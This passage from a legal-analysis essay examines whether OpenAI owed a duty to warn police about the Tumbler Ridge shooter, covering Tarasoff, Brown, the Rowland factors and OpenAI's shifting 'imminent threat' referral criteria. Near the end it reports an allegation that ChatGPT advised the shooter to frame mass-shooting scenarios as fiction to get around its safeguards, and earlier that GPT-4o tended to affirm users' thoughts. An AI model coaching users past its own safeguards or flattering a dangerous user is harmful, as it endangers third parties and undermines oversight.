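The plaintiffs have more support for the premise about knowledge than for the other three. OpenAI admits that it found and banned the account, and the judge must assume for now that trained reviewers saw a credible threat of gun violence. What employees learn in the course of their work generally counts as their employer's knowledge, so showing that Altman had never heard of the account would not help OpenAI.

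OpenAI can reply that it knew little about the shooter beyond what she had typed. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that clinicians assess a threat partly by what they know of the patient's life, including psychiatric or criminal history and access to weapons. Police knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and about firearms in her home. OpenAI's reply is a fair point about how well it could judge the danger, but a weaker reason for keeping the chats from the police, who already had much of the context it lacked.

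The 1,800 refusals are also awkward for the company, because they imply that ChatGPT treated her requests as unacceptable more than 1,800 times. But a chatbot can refuse a request without any employee hearing about it, so the number doesn't show what the staff knew. It is also unclear how many of the refusals came before the ban.

The attack came eight months after the review. Poddar broke off his treatment about two months before he killed Tarasoff, and the court still allowed the claim against his therapists, so closing the account would not automatically have ended any existing duty. But OpenAI can argue that what it knew in June was little help in predicting what the shooter would do the following winter.

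### Why knowledge alone does not create a duty

The duty in *Tarasoff* requires a special relationship as well as knowledge of the danger, though popular accounts often make knowledge sound sufficient. *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, an article by Drexel law professor Anat Lior reposted by VOX-Pol, explains the logic of the case as a matter of special knowledge. Lior's fuller account in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) adds the special relationship, requiring that the danger come from individuals "for whom one bears a particular responsibility". Without that condition, the court would have had to hold the campus police liable as well, since they also knew about Poddar's threat.

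The Supreme Court of California removed most of the remaining doubt in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three young athletes had sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, and the United States Olympic Committee over sexual abuse by their coach. An appeal court let the claim against USA Taekwondo go ahead because it could control the coach by barring him from competitions. The court dismissed the claim against the Olympic Committee, which had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. The athletes argued that the policy factors in *Rowland v. Christian*, such as foreseeability and moral blame, could create a duty even without a special relationship.

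The court rejected that argument and set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person, or whether something else created a duty to protect, such as the defendant having caused the danger. If neither applies, the claim fails. Otherwise, the judge uses the *Rowland* factors to decide whether policy reasons justify limiting the duty or refusing to impose it.

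Under this test, OpenAI's knowledge matters mainly at the second step, because it bears on whether the harm was foreseeable. The plaintiffs cannot use that knowledge to satisfy the first step, so their second premise is wrong as a statement of California law, even if it is morally appealing.

*Doe v. Internet Brands* shows how strict the rule can be. Two men used Model Mayhem, a networking site for models, to find women whom they lured to fake auditions, drugged and raped. One victim sued the site's owner, alleging that it had known about the men for months before they contacted her and had warned nobody. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, did not block her claim, because she wanted a warning from the company itself, not the removal of anyone's posts. The court did not decide whether the company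 owed her a duty to warn. The trial judge later dismissed the case because the victim had no special relationship with the site that would support such a duty.

The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of duty in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). Wesley Greer asked on an anonymous social networking site where he could buy heroin. The site notified him when a dealer replied, and he died after taking heroin that contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site had steered him towards the dealer. The court held that Section 230 protected the company and that it owed Greer no duty of care, since it had no special relationship with him and its notifications worked the same way whatever the topic. Judge Corley will normally follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law unless a state court has since ruled differently, and *Brown* gives her no reason to be more generous to plaintiffs.

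The best distinction from these cases is that both websites carried messages between people, whereas ChatGPT produces half of the conversation. Edelson drew a similar contrast with a search engine when the September suits were filed, according to Claims Journal (2026): "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" A chatbot is more involved than a search engine, but that mainly supports the argument that OpenAI's own conduct made the shooter more dangerous, which could create a duty without any special relationship. It does not explain why OpenAI would have been responsible for controlling her. The plaintiffs also have a weaker connection to OpenAI than Doe and Greer had to the websites that they or their families sued, because Doe and Greer had used those websites.

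### ChatGPT as an unlicensed therapist

The plaintiffs use the comparison with a therapist to supply the missing relationship, and they rely partly on Altman's own remarks about how people use ChatGPT. In the best known, he told the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025 that people, especially young people, use it as a therapist or life coach. GPT-4o also allegedly tended to affirm users' thoughts, which a lonely or disturbed person could easily experience as counselling.

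OpenAI itself added to this evidence when it said, in a separate lawsuit about a stalker, that it had strengthened ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments, working closely with mental health clinicians", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If ChatGPT suggested professional help to the shooter more than 500 times, they must also have spent a lot of time discussing her state of mind.

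All of this shows that people confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, and that OpenAI knows it, but not that OpenAI agreed to treat anyone. The company tells users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and 500 suggestions that she see a professional are hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT presented itself as one. Altman's remark to Von does not show such an agreement either, because his point was that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection that conversations with a therapist have. He thought they should have it, but he was describing a difference between the two.

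California forbids people to practise psychology without a licence, and courts generally hold anyone who takes on professional work to the standards of the profession, licensed or not. The plaintiffs can therefore fairly say that OpenAI should not escape a therapist's duty because it lacks a therapist's qualifications. But this argument only helps them if OpenAI was practising psychology. Nobody thinks a bartender owes the *Tarasoff* duty because he listens to a customer's troubles every night.

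Lior argues that a duty to warn would fit AI companies more easily than therapists in one respect, because the companies do not owe their users the same strict confidentiality. This is a good reason for lawmakers to consider such a duty, but it weakens the plaintiffs' argument from *Tarasoff*, since a relationship with little confidentiality looks less like therapy.

It is also unclear who would count as the therapist. ChatGPT exchanged messages with the shooter, but software cannot owe a legal duty. The safety team had a reason to worry about her, but its members never spoke to her and their job was to enforce the usage policy. In *Tarasoff*, the same therapist treated Poddar and recognised the danger. The plaintiffs must attribute both ChatGPT's conversations and the safety team's knowledge to OpenAI. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI built the software and employs the team, but no California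 appeal court has found a therapeutic relationship by combining the two in this way.

#### Counsellors who are not therapists

The closest precedent on unlicensed counselling favours OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of Kenneth Nally, a young man who had killed himself, sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. After an earlier overdose, he had told two of the pastors he was sorry he had survived, and neither had passed this on. The parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist.

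The Supreme Court of California held that the pastors, whom it called nontherapist counsellors, had no such duty. Earlier cases had imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals, which had far more control over their patients than the pastors had over Nally. The court also feared that liability would discourage people from offering this kind of help, and noted that the legislature had chosen not to require clergy to hold a therapist's licence.

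*Nally* differs from the Tumbler Ridge case because Nally was a danger to himself, and California judges have been less willing to require a breach of confidence in such cases than when a patient threatens someone else. Chatbots also have no religious freedom to protect, and the legislature has not exempted them from licensing as it did clergy. But the pastors had done far more than OpenAI to take on the role of counsellor. They met Nally in person, knew him well and offered counselling as part of their work. If that did not give them a therapist's duties, it is hard to see why ChatGPT's replies would give OpenAI those duties.

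#### Dependence and control

The plaintiffs can cite *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), which extended special relationships to a new setting. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed his classmate Katherine Rosen in a chemistry laboratory. University staff knew that he had been hearing voices and that he thought other students were insulting him. The Supreme Court of California held that a university has a special relationship with its students during activities connected to its teaching, and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence during those activities.

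The court explained that in such relationships, one side tends to depend for protection on the other, which has more control over the means of providing it. The relationships also tend to have boundaries, so the duty covers a limited community and not the public at large. The side that owes the duty often benefits from the relationship, as a university does from its students' fees.

OpenAI had no such tie to the students at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, so the plaintiffs must apply these features to its relationship with the shooter. They can argue that OpenAI made money from its users, encouraged them to depend on ChatGPT and could read, restrict or close any account. But OpenAI could control only her use of its own product, and after it banned her, she opened another account. According to IT之家, OpenAI also says that she later complained about a new version of ChatGPT, announced that she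 would switch to other AI tools and reduced her use by more than 90%. If that is accurate, she was neither very dependent on ChatGPT nor under OpenAI's control.

The plaintiffs have a reasonable answer on control, because Poddar could walk away from his therapists too, and did. Therapists were different because society already recognised that their professional relationship with patients carried responsibilities. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's more recent summary of the law, lists four relationships that can oblige someone to protect others from a dangerous person: parent and dependent child, custodian and person in custody, employer and employee whose job makes the harm easier, and mental-health professional and patient. Courts may add to the list, but the relationship between a company and a customer would be a much larger addition than any of these, particularly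 when the company has hundreds of millions of customers.

A judge could avoid that problem by recognising a special relationship only with users who rely on a chatbot for mental-health support. The company would then have to know which users those are, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the shooter was one of them. A federal trial judge is unlikely to take this step, because she would have to predict what California's highest court would do and cannot ask it. That court accepts such questions from federal appeals courts but not from trial courts.

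### Whether the victims were identifiable

The plaintiffs allege only "on information and belief" that the victims were identifiable. They had little choice in April, because they did not have the conversations that OpenAI held. Federal courts accept such allegations when the other side holds the evidence or the known facts make the allegation plausible, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017). The wording alone should therefore not defeat the claim, but the plaintiffs still need facts from which a judge could infer that the shooter had pointed to her victims.

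The safety team allegedly saw a threat against real people, but there is little public evidence yet that it knew who they were. If the shooter said only that she wanted to kill people, with no sign of whom or where, the plaintiffs would have the same problem as the family in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, whose son was one of many children in a neighbourhood. A reference to her school would be much better for the plaintiffs. Judge Corley's order of 3 December to release most of the logs should make it easier to tell which she wrote, and the plaintiffs could ask to amend their complaint to quote anything helpful.

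Lior regards the lack of a named target as a general difficulty with applying *Tarasoff* to chatbots, because people often talk to them about violence in the abstract. The stalking suit is an exception. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", that employees then restored it, and that she told the company she was his target and asked for help. If those allegations are true, OpenAI did not have to work out who the victim was. Doe would still have to show that it owed her a duty, but her position would be much stronger than that of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

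The plaintiffs might also argue that the requirement makes little sense for their claim. They say OpenAI should have told the police, who needed to know who the shooter was more than who her intended victims were. Tobriner made much the same argument in his dissent in *Thompson*. The argument is sensible for a police referral, but a federal judge would have to follow the majority.

### The Rowland factors

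If the judge does find a special relationship, she moves to the second step and asks whether policy reasons count against the duty. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the Supreme Court of California told judges to apply the *Rowland* factors to a general category of conduct, not only to the case before them, because the answer will govern later cases too.

Much therefore depends on how she describes the category. The plaintiffs would want a narrow one, such as AI companies whose own reviewers have identified a user as a credible threat to others. OpenAI would prefer a broad one that includes all companies whose users write about violence. The narrow description fits the alleged facts better, and it would leave most companies and conversations outside the duty.

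Foreseeability favours the plaintiffs if the judge accepts that description, because people whose job was to assess such accounts allegedly took this one seriously. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's leaders made their decision with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence". OpenAI's best reply is that few people who write about shootings commit one, and that its reviewers had only text to go on. That reply is weaker because the judge has to assume the reviewers did not doubt the threat.

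The certainty of the injuries is a minor factor here, which OpenAI could use mainly against plaintiffs whose losses are psychological or financial.

OpenAI's conduct is not very closely connected to the deaths. The shooter's own choices, and whatever the RCMP would have done with a warning, came between the June decision and the attack. The plaintiffs can answer that her violence was the danger a warning was meant to avert, so it should not excuse the failure to give one. California courts accept that reasoning in many third-party crime cases. The role of the police is a harder problem for the plaintiffs, since OpenAI could not have arrested the shooter or taken away her guns. This factor probably favours OpenAI slightly, although the plaintiffs could still prove causation at trial.

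The plaintiffs' best allegation on moral blame is that executives overruled the safety team. Claims Journal reports that the September complaints describe a "conscious decision" not to warn, which looks worse than an oversight. Courts also tend to see more blame when a defendant profits from the activity that led to the harm. In its defence, OpenAI closed the account and says the account did not meet its test for calling the police. A court would be far more forgiving if OpenAI applied that test in good faith, even with terrible results, than if it was protecting its image, as the plaintiffs allege.

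A duty could also prevent future harm by giving companies a reason to report users whom their reviewers believe to be dangerous. Lior warns that companies might instead stop monitoring conversations so that they never know enough to be liable, though she doubts that courts would tolerate such wilful blindness. But a court could stop it only by requiring companies to look for dangerous users, a much wider duty than the one the plaintiffs describe. The narrow category is attractive because it leaves ordinary conversations alone, but it puts liability only on companies that monitor them.

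The burden on OpenAI and on the community is likely to be the most disputed factor. For the plaintiffs, the burden is one phone call about an account that staff had already read. They can cite *Regents*, where the court was less worried about the burden because the university already had ways of identifying and responding to threats. OpenAI has a safety team that does similar work. The company's answer is that the same rule would apply to every account. Lior contrasts a therapist's limited number of patients with the millions of people who use a chatbot, and CIGI expects that companies facing liability would err on the side of caution. They would then report many people who pose no danger. Limiting the duty to cases where reviewers had recommended a referral would reduce the number of such reports, but reviewers might recommend more referrals once they knew that failing to report could lead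 to a lawsuit.

The last factor is insurance, which rarely decides a case. The plaintiffs can argue that a company of OpenAI's size can insure itself or absorb the loss, while the families cannot. OpenAI can reply that insurers have too little experience of such claims to price them.

Taken together, the *Rowland* factors would probably not defeat a duty limited to users whom a company's own reviewers had judged to be credible threats, but they would count heavily against any broader duty. This helps the plaintiffs only if they pass the first step, and the *Rowland* factors cannot help them do that.

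### How much does prior human review matter?

The lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is a useful comparison because it also involves OpenAI and a similar kind of attack. OpenAI says it identified an account associated with the gunman shortly after the shooting and "proactively" gave information to the police, according to Mother Jones. In its motion to dismiss, reported by Law360, the company argues it could not have known what he planned.

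That defence is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account months before the attack. The review matters a great deal to foreseeability, moral blame and breach. The plaintiffs in Florida, who have no prior review to cite, must argue that OpenAI should have spotted the danger, while the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs in California can argue that it did.

Whether an employee reviewed the account matters much less to the special relationship. If using ChatGPT as a confidant makes OpenAI a therapist, then OpenAI had that relationship with every user who confided in it, whether or not an employee read the conversations. That could include the Florida gunman as well as Van Rootselaar. Under the original 1976 version of *Tarasoff*, which covers threats a therapist should have recognised, OpenAI might then owe a duty to the possible victims of a vast number of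 users whose accounts it had never reviewed. This is the main weakness of the therapist theory. The comparison with therapy doesn't depend on the fact that sets Tumbler Ridge apart, which is that people at OpenAI looked at the account.

*Gavalas v. Google*, which Lior discusses, falls between these extremes. A father says Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself, and Google's systems allegedly flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. The stalking suit goes further than Tumbler Ridge because Doe says she contacted OpenAI herself. The details below about what the companies knew beforehand are allegations, except that OpenAI admits the Tumbler Ridge ban and has given its own account of Florida State.

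| Lawsuit | What the company had before the harm | Who was in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State | No reported human review; OpenAI says it found the account afterwards | People on a university campus |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | 38 automated flags, but no restriction of the account | The user himself |
| Tumbler Ridge | An automated flag, human review and a ban | People at a school; whether OpenAI could identify them is disputed |
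| Doe's stalking suit | A flag, a ban that employees reversed, and a warning from the target | Doe, who had identified herself |

Lior calls the Tumbler Ridge case "relatively straightforward" because automated systems flagged the content and people then reviewed it. That is true of the question of whether OpenAI had enough information to act. A court could also sensibly limit a duty to accounts that staff had reviewed, which would exclude the millions they had never seen. But under *Brown*, the review would not easily create the special relationship. The plaintiffs would have a better chance of using the review to argue that OpenAI took on the task of screening for violence and then did it carelessly.

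A ruling in Florida would not settle the matter in California. Florida courts have their own approach to negligence, and one of the state's appeal courts declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991. In the Florida case, a woman whose husband died in the attack has argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, Law360 reports. A free speech defence fits a claim about ChatGPT's replies to the gunman better than a claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

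The Florida shooting may still help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that the harm was foreseeable. When OpenAI's safety team reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, the company had known for about two months that a ChatGPT user was accused of a mass shooting at a place of education.

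## OpenAI's "imminent threat" standard

Even if OpenAI owed the people of Tumbler Ridge a duty of care, the plaintiffs would have to prove that OpenAI breached it. OpenAI says its staff applied the company's test for referring an account to police and found that the shooter's account did not meet it. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI misapplied the test, or that no reasonable company would have used such a test.

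### From an automated flag to a referral

OpenAI described its review process in *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post of 26 August 2025 that was mostly about users in emotional distress. When the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on its usage policies reads them and can ban the account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer" the case to law enforcement.

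Because its published rule used the word "may", OpenAI could decline to report even a case that met the test to the police without breaking the rule. It did not explain how it would decide, or who would. Bond reported that the September complaints allege that Lehane and Altman approve these decisions. Kwon says the investigators and the legal department both define and apply the standards for reporting users, which would mean that the teams that judged the shooter's account also wrote the test.

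OpenAI also left it unclear which police force it would contact. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether it would be the one where the user lives or the one where OpenAI is headquartered. For a user in a small town in British Columbia, that choice could delay the police response.

The shooter's account went through a similar process in June 2025, according to a letter that O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canadian ministers after the attack. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral to police. OpenAI said in an email quoted in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* that the threshold for a referral was higher than for a ban. The ban is therefore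 not an admission that the account met the threshold for a referral.

### When OpenAI published the test

OpenAI appears to have first published the "imminent threat" wording in the August 2025 post. Al-Sibai, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, wrote that week that the company had "quietly announced" it. The post appeared about two months after the ban, so the complaint applies a later policy to the June decision when it uses that wording as the standard.

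This may make little difference. Companies often publish rules they have already been following, and O'Leary explained the June decision in similar language, writing that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". But she wrote that after the shooting, on behalf of a company defending its decision. The protocol the reviewers were using in June 2025 would be much better evidence, and the plaintiffs can ask for it in discovery.

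### Credible, imminent, specific and serious

A threat is serious if the harm would be grave, and credible if the person probably means it and could carry it out. It is imminent if the violence is likely to happen soon, and specific if it points to a particular victim, place or method. A threat can have some of these qualities without the others. "I'm going to slap my brother tonight" is specific and imminent, but not very serious. A chemist's detailed plan to bomb a stadium in two years is serious, specific and probably credible, but not imminent.

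OpenAI has combined these ideas in different ways over time. Its current version is in *Our commitment to community safety*, a post dated 28 April 2026, the day before the families sued in California.

| | June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | August 2025 post | April 2026 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look for | "Planning" | A "threat" | A "risk" |
| Credible | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
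| Imminent | Required | Required | Required |
| Specific | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The user need not state a target, means or timing |
| Serious | Not mentioned | "Serious physical harm" | A reason for deeper investigation, but not part of the final test |
| What follows | A referral | OpenAI "may refer" the case | "We notify law enforcement" |

Imminence is the only quality that all three versions require. It could explain why OpenAI's leaders and its safety team read the same conversations differently. The team allegedly concluded that the account posed "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". An executive could agree that the threat was credible and serious and still decide against a referral because the executive saw no sign that an attack would happen soon.

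O'Leary did not specify which part of the test the account failed. The test required "credible and imminent planning", so the account could have failed on either quality. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quoted the phrase as "credible or imminent", which would mean that OpenAI had found neither, but the letter has "and". If the company's records show that it doubted only the timing, its explanation and the plaintiffs' description of the safety team's findings could both be true. If executives decided that the threat was not credible, they overruled the people trained to assess it and would need to explain why.

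People can also disagree in good faith about what "imminent" means. One reviewer might consider the danger imminent whenever a person with access to guns keeps describing shootings, because that person could act on any day. Another might require some evidence that the day is near. According to IT之家, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar after she had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. A reviewer could interpret those descriptions as a growing fixation or as a series of stories.

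Relying on imminence creates a further problem when the usual response to a violent user is a ban. If reviewers find a credible threat that is not yet imminent, they close the account and can no longer see whether it becomes imminent. A therapist who decides that a patient is not yet dangerous can usually ask again the following week. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but O'Leary acknowledged that it had missed the shooter's second account.

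### What OpenAI changed after the ban

O'Leary wrote to the ministers on 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the shooting and two days after a meeting that had disappointed them. She said OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental-health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers could now find a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing. She wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

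OpenAI therefore no longer requires a user to have stated a target, method or date, but the risk of violence must still be imminent. If the user gives no date, reviewers have to infer the timing from other signs, such as a recent gun purchase or a message that reads like a goodbye.

It is not clear when OpenAI adopted the new criteria. "Several months ago" suggests a date before the shooting, but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date. If the company adopted them in October 2025, it would have had both a record of the account and a test that the account met for about four months before the attack. The plaintiffs could argue that a careful company would have reviewed its recent bans as soon as it decided that its old test had been too strict.

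Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a review of that kind in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI to reassess whether to refer any of the messages it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP. That would take much more work than one phone call. A review limited to accounts banned for violence would be smaller and would have included the shooter's account.

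O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Solomon later said that Altman had agreed to add Canadian experts in mental health and law to the office that assesses threats. Eby called the company's commitments "cold comfort" and argued that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they faced no apparent consequences for failing to meet them.

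OpenAI described its process in more detail in the April post. Its automated tools include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models. Reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They escalate cases that show signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk using "structured criteria" that the company has not published.

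The April wording is also firmer about notifying police. OpenAI now writes that it notifies law enforcement of an imminent and credible risk, whereas in August 2025 it wrote that it "may" do so. But OpenAI still decides whether a risk is imminent and credible, so it has given up less discretion than the new wording suggests.

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), and it did not break the total down by country or result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the revised criteria have led to more referrals, or whether the RCMP has received any of them. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

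OpenAI does publish precise numbers in other areas. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests from governments for data. American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find, but has no similar requirement for threats of violence.

Rijo also describes a case that OpenAI cited as evidence that its referrals work. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his young son and attacking the police. He denies guilt. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June and the referral cannot be one of the 200. The case also partly answers heise online's question, since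 OpenAI warned American authorities first even though the user was in Brazil.

Some of the newer measures do not involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, but only if they have linked their account to the teenager's. Judge Corley noted in the order reported by The Canadian Press that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a minor. But OpenAI did not introduce linked accounts until the autumn of 2025, after the ban.

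### What other companies publish

Other chatbot companies gave themselves similar freedom in policies published by 2025. Google's policy on government requests allowed it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believed this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and Google gave school shootings as an example. Meta wrote in its rules for Facebook and Instagram that it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reserved a general right in its privacy policy to disclose data to protect people's safety.

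Google and Meta did not use the word "imminent" in those passages, but the comparison with OpenAI is loose because Google was describing how it responds when police ask for data, and Meta was writing mainly about posts that other people can see. OpenAI was more open than the other companies about how its staff review private chatbot conversations and when they might call the police.

OpenAI also has a separate test for police requests. Its policy on government data requests, which took effect in January, allows it to disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving "a danger of death or serious physical injury" (OpenAI, 2026). This closely follows the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, the American law that restricts what communications companies may disclose about their users. Congress wrote "immediate danger" into that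 exception in 2001 and removed "immediate" the following year. The Act still requires an emergency that calls for disclosure without delay. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

Canada's private-sector privacy law also has an emergency exception. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that the American and Canadian exceptions both permit disclosure without requiring it. OpenAI therefore cannot say that American law required it to wait for an imminent threat before reporting, though it can say that no statute required it to report one.

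### Four invented threats

The table below compares these tests using examples. The last column shows whether a licensed California therapist who heard the same thing from the user would be immune from a lawsuit under section 43.92.

| Invented example | August 2025 wording | Revised criteria | Section 43.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to shoot Daniel Reyes outside his office tomorrow." | OpenAI may refer the user | OpenAI notifies the police | No immunity unless the therapist tries to tell both Reyes and the police |
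| "I'm going to shoot people at my school someday." | Probably no referral | Depends on other signs that violence is near | Depends on whether the students are reasonably identifiable |
| A short story in which a pupil plans a shooting at the user's own school | No referral unless reviewers see a real plan behind the story | A referral is possible if other conversations suggest a real plan | Probably immune |
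| "I'll kill my boss on Friday," and an hour later, "Forget it, I was just angry." | Could go either way | Depends on whether the risk is still credible | Probably no immunity without a warning, if the therapist believed the threat |

In the first example, all the tests support telling the police, but only the therapist has a reason to tell Reyes as well. Speed also matters, because a message about tomorrow is useful only if a reviewer reads it today. OpenAI has not published how long conversations wait for review.

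The word "someday" would probably rule out a referral under the 2025 wording, however sincere the user was. Under the revised criteria, a missing date no longer rules out a referral by itself, but reviewers would still need some reason to think the violence could happen soon. OpenAI's reviewers can only read what the user has typed, while a therapist could ask whether the patient has a gun or has chosen a day.

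Fiction is harder to judge because many people write violent stories and very few of them are planning violence. A therapist who hears such a story has probably not received a threat, and is likely to be immune from liability. OpenAI's reviewers would look for details that a story doesn't need, such as which doors at a real school are locked in the morning. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press. If that happened before the ban and the reviewers saw it, OpenAI could hardly argue that they were entitled to treat her scenarios as harmless fiction.

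When a user withdraws a threat, reviewers must decide whether to believe them. Most people who write something like the last example were probably just angry, but a user who realises that a threat might get their account closed has a good reason to take it back. A therapist faces the same doubt and has more at stake personally, because section 43.92 has no exception for threats the patient withdraws. The therapist could argue that the threat was never serious, but calling the boss and the police would be safer.

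Van Rootselaar's conversations may resemble the school example, the story or neither. If they contained no date and no clear statement of intent, OpenAI could plausibly have decided in good faith that they didn't meet its 2025 test. The plaintiffs would then do better to challenge the test itself than OpenAI's application of it.

### Was the test reasonable?

A company's own rules are useful evidence of what reasonable care requires, but the law does not let the company set that standard for itself. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the Supreme Court of California held that the jury should have been allowed to consider the police department's safety rules when deciding what reasonable care required. Breaking such a rule does not automatically make someone negligent, because an employer may require more care than the law does.

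*Dillenbeck* would help the plaintiffs if internal documents showed that the account met the June 2025 test and executives still refused to refer it. OpenAI could answer that its test left it free to refuse, but a jury might reasonably question the purpose of such a test. *Dillenbeck* would be less useful if the account did not meet the test, because OpenAI could then present the same test as evidence that it had acted carefully.

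정 (2026), a South Korean lawyer, explains in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* why that would not settle the legal question. The law can require a report even when an account doesn't meet a company's internal threshold, so the court has to decide whether the threshold itself met the legal standard of care.

American judges have long taken this view, even of rules that a whole industry follows. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned their crews about. Most tug owners did not provide radios, but the federal appeals court in New York still held the owners of these two tugs liable, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI therefore could not win on breach just by showing that Google or Meta would also have stayed silent.

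Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later suggested a formula for deciding which precautions are reasonable. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one in every thousand accounts like the shooter's leads to an attack that kills eight people, and a referral always prevents it. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is certainly too optimistic. A thousand referrals would then save eight lives, or one for every 125 referrals. Many jurors would think that worth the police time and the intrusion on the 999 people who were never going to kill anyone.

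Imminence matters, though it is not a separate part of the formula, because imminent violence is usually easier to predict and a distant threat leaves time to try something less drastic than calling the police. OpenAI can defend its test on both grounds. It can also argue that reviewers need a rule they can apply consistently to a very large number of users. O'Leary's letter cites users' privacy as another reason for caution.

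The second ground is weak on these facts. OpenAI's less drastic step was a ban, which ended its view of the account without reducing the shooter's access to guns. If the threat was credible and serious but not imminent, someone still needed to monitor her, and the ban left OpenAI unable to do so. This seems to be the plaintiffs' best argument on breach, and it does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI acted in bad faith. However, because OpenAI applies the same test to every such account, attacking it lets the company raise the issue of how many other users would be reported to the police under a looser one.

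This matters only if the judge first finds that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, either through a special relationship or because the rule amounted to a promise to protect them.

### Can the plaintiffs use the later changes?

The plaintiffs may not be able to use all of O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account at trial, even though it sounds close to a confession. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally cannot prove negligence by showing that the defendant later took measures that would have made the harm less likely. One reason is that such measures don't amount to an admission of fault. A shop that adds a handrail after a customer falls on its stairs has not admitted that the stairs were dangerous. Lawmakers also did not want to discourage shops from making such repairs.

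Rule 407 covers only measures that a defendant takes after the injury. A 1997 amendment clarified that the relevant date is that of the injury, not that of the decision that allegedly caused it. If OpenAI revised its criteria before 10 February 2026, as O'Leary's "several months ago" implies, the rule does not exclude the revision from evidence. OpenAI told the ministers about the earlier change to show that it had already been improving, but may have given the plaintiffs evidence that a later change would not have provided.

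The April and October 2026 announcements came after the shooting, so Rule 407 would normally cover the changes they describe. O'Leary's comment about the banned account is harder to classify. She wrote it after the shooting, but it is an assessment of an earlier decision, not a safety measure. In *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that Rule 407 did not exclude a report written after a plane crash, because a report on what went wrong is different from the steps taken to fix it. The plaintiffs could use that reasoning to argue that a jury should hear her comment.

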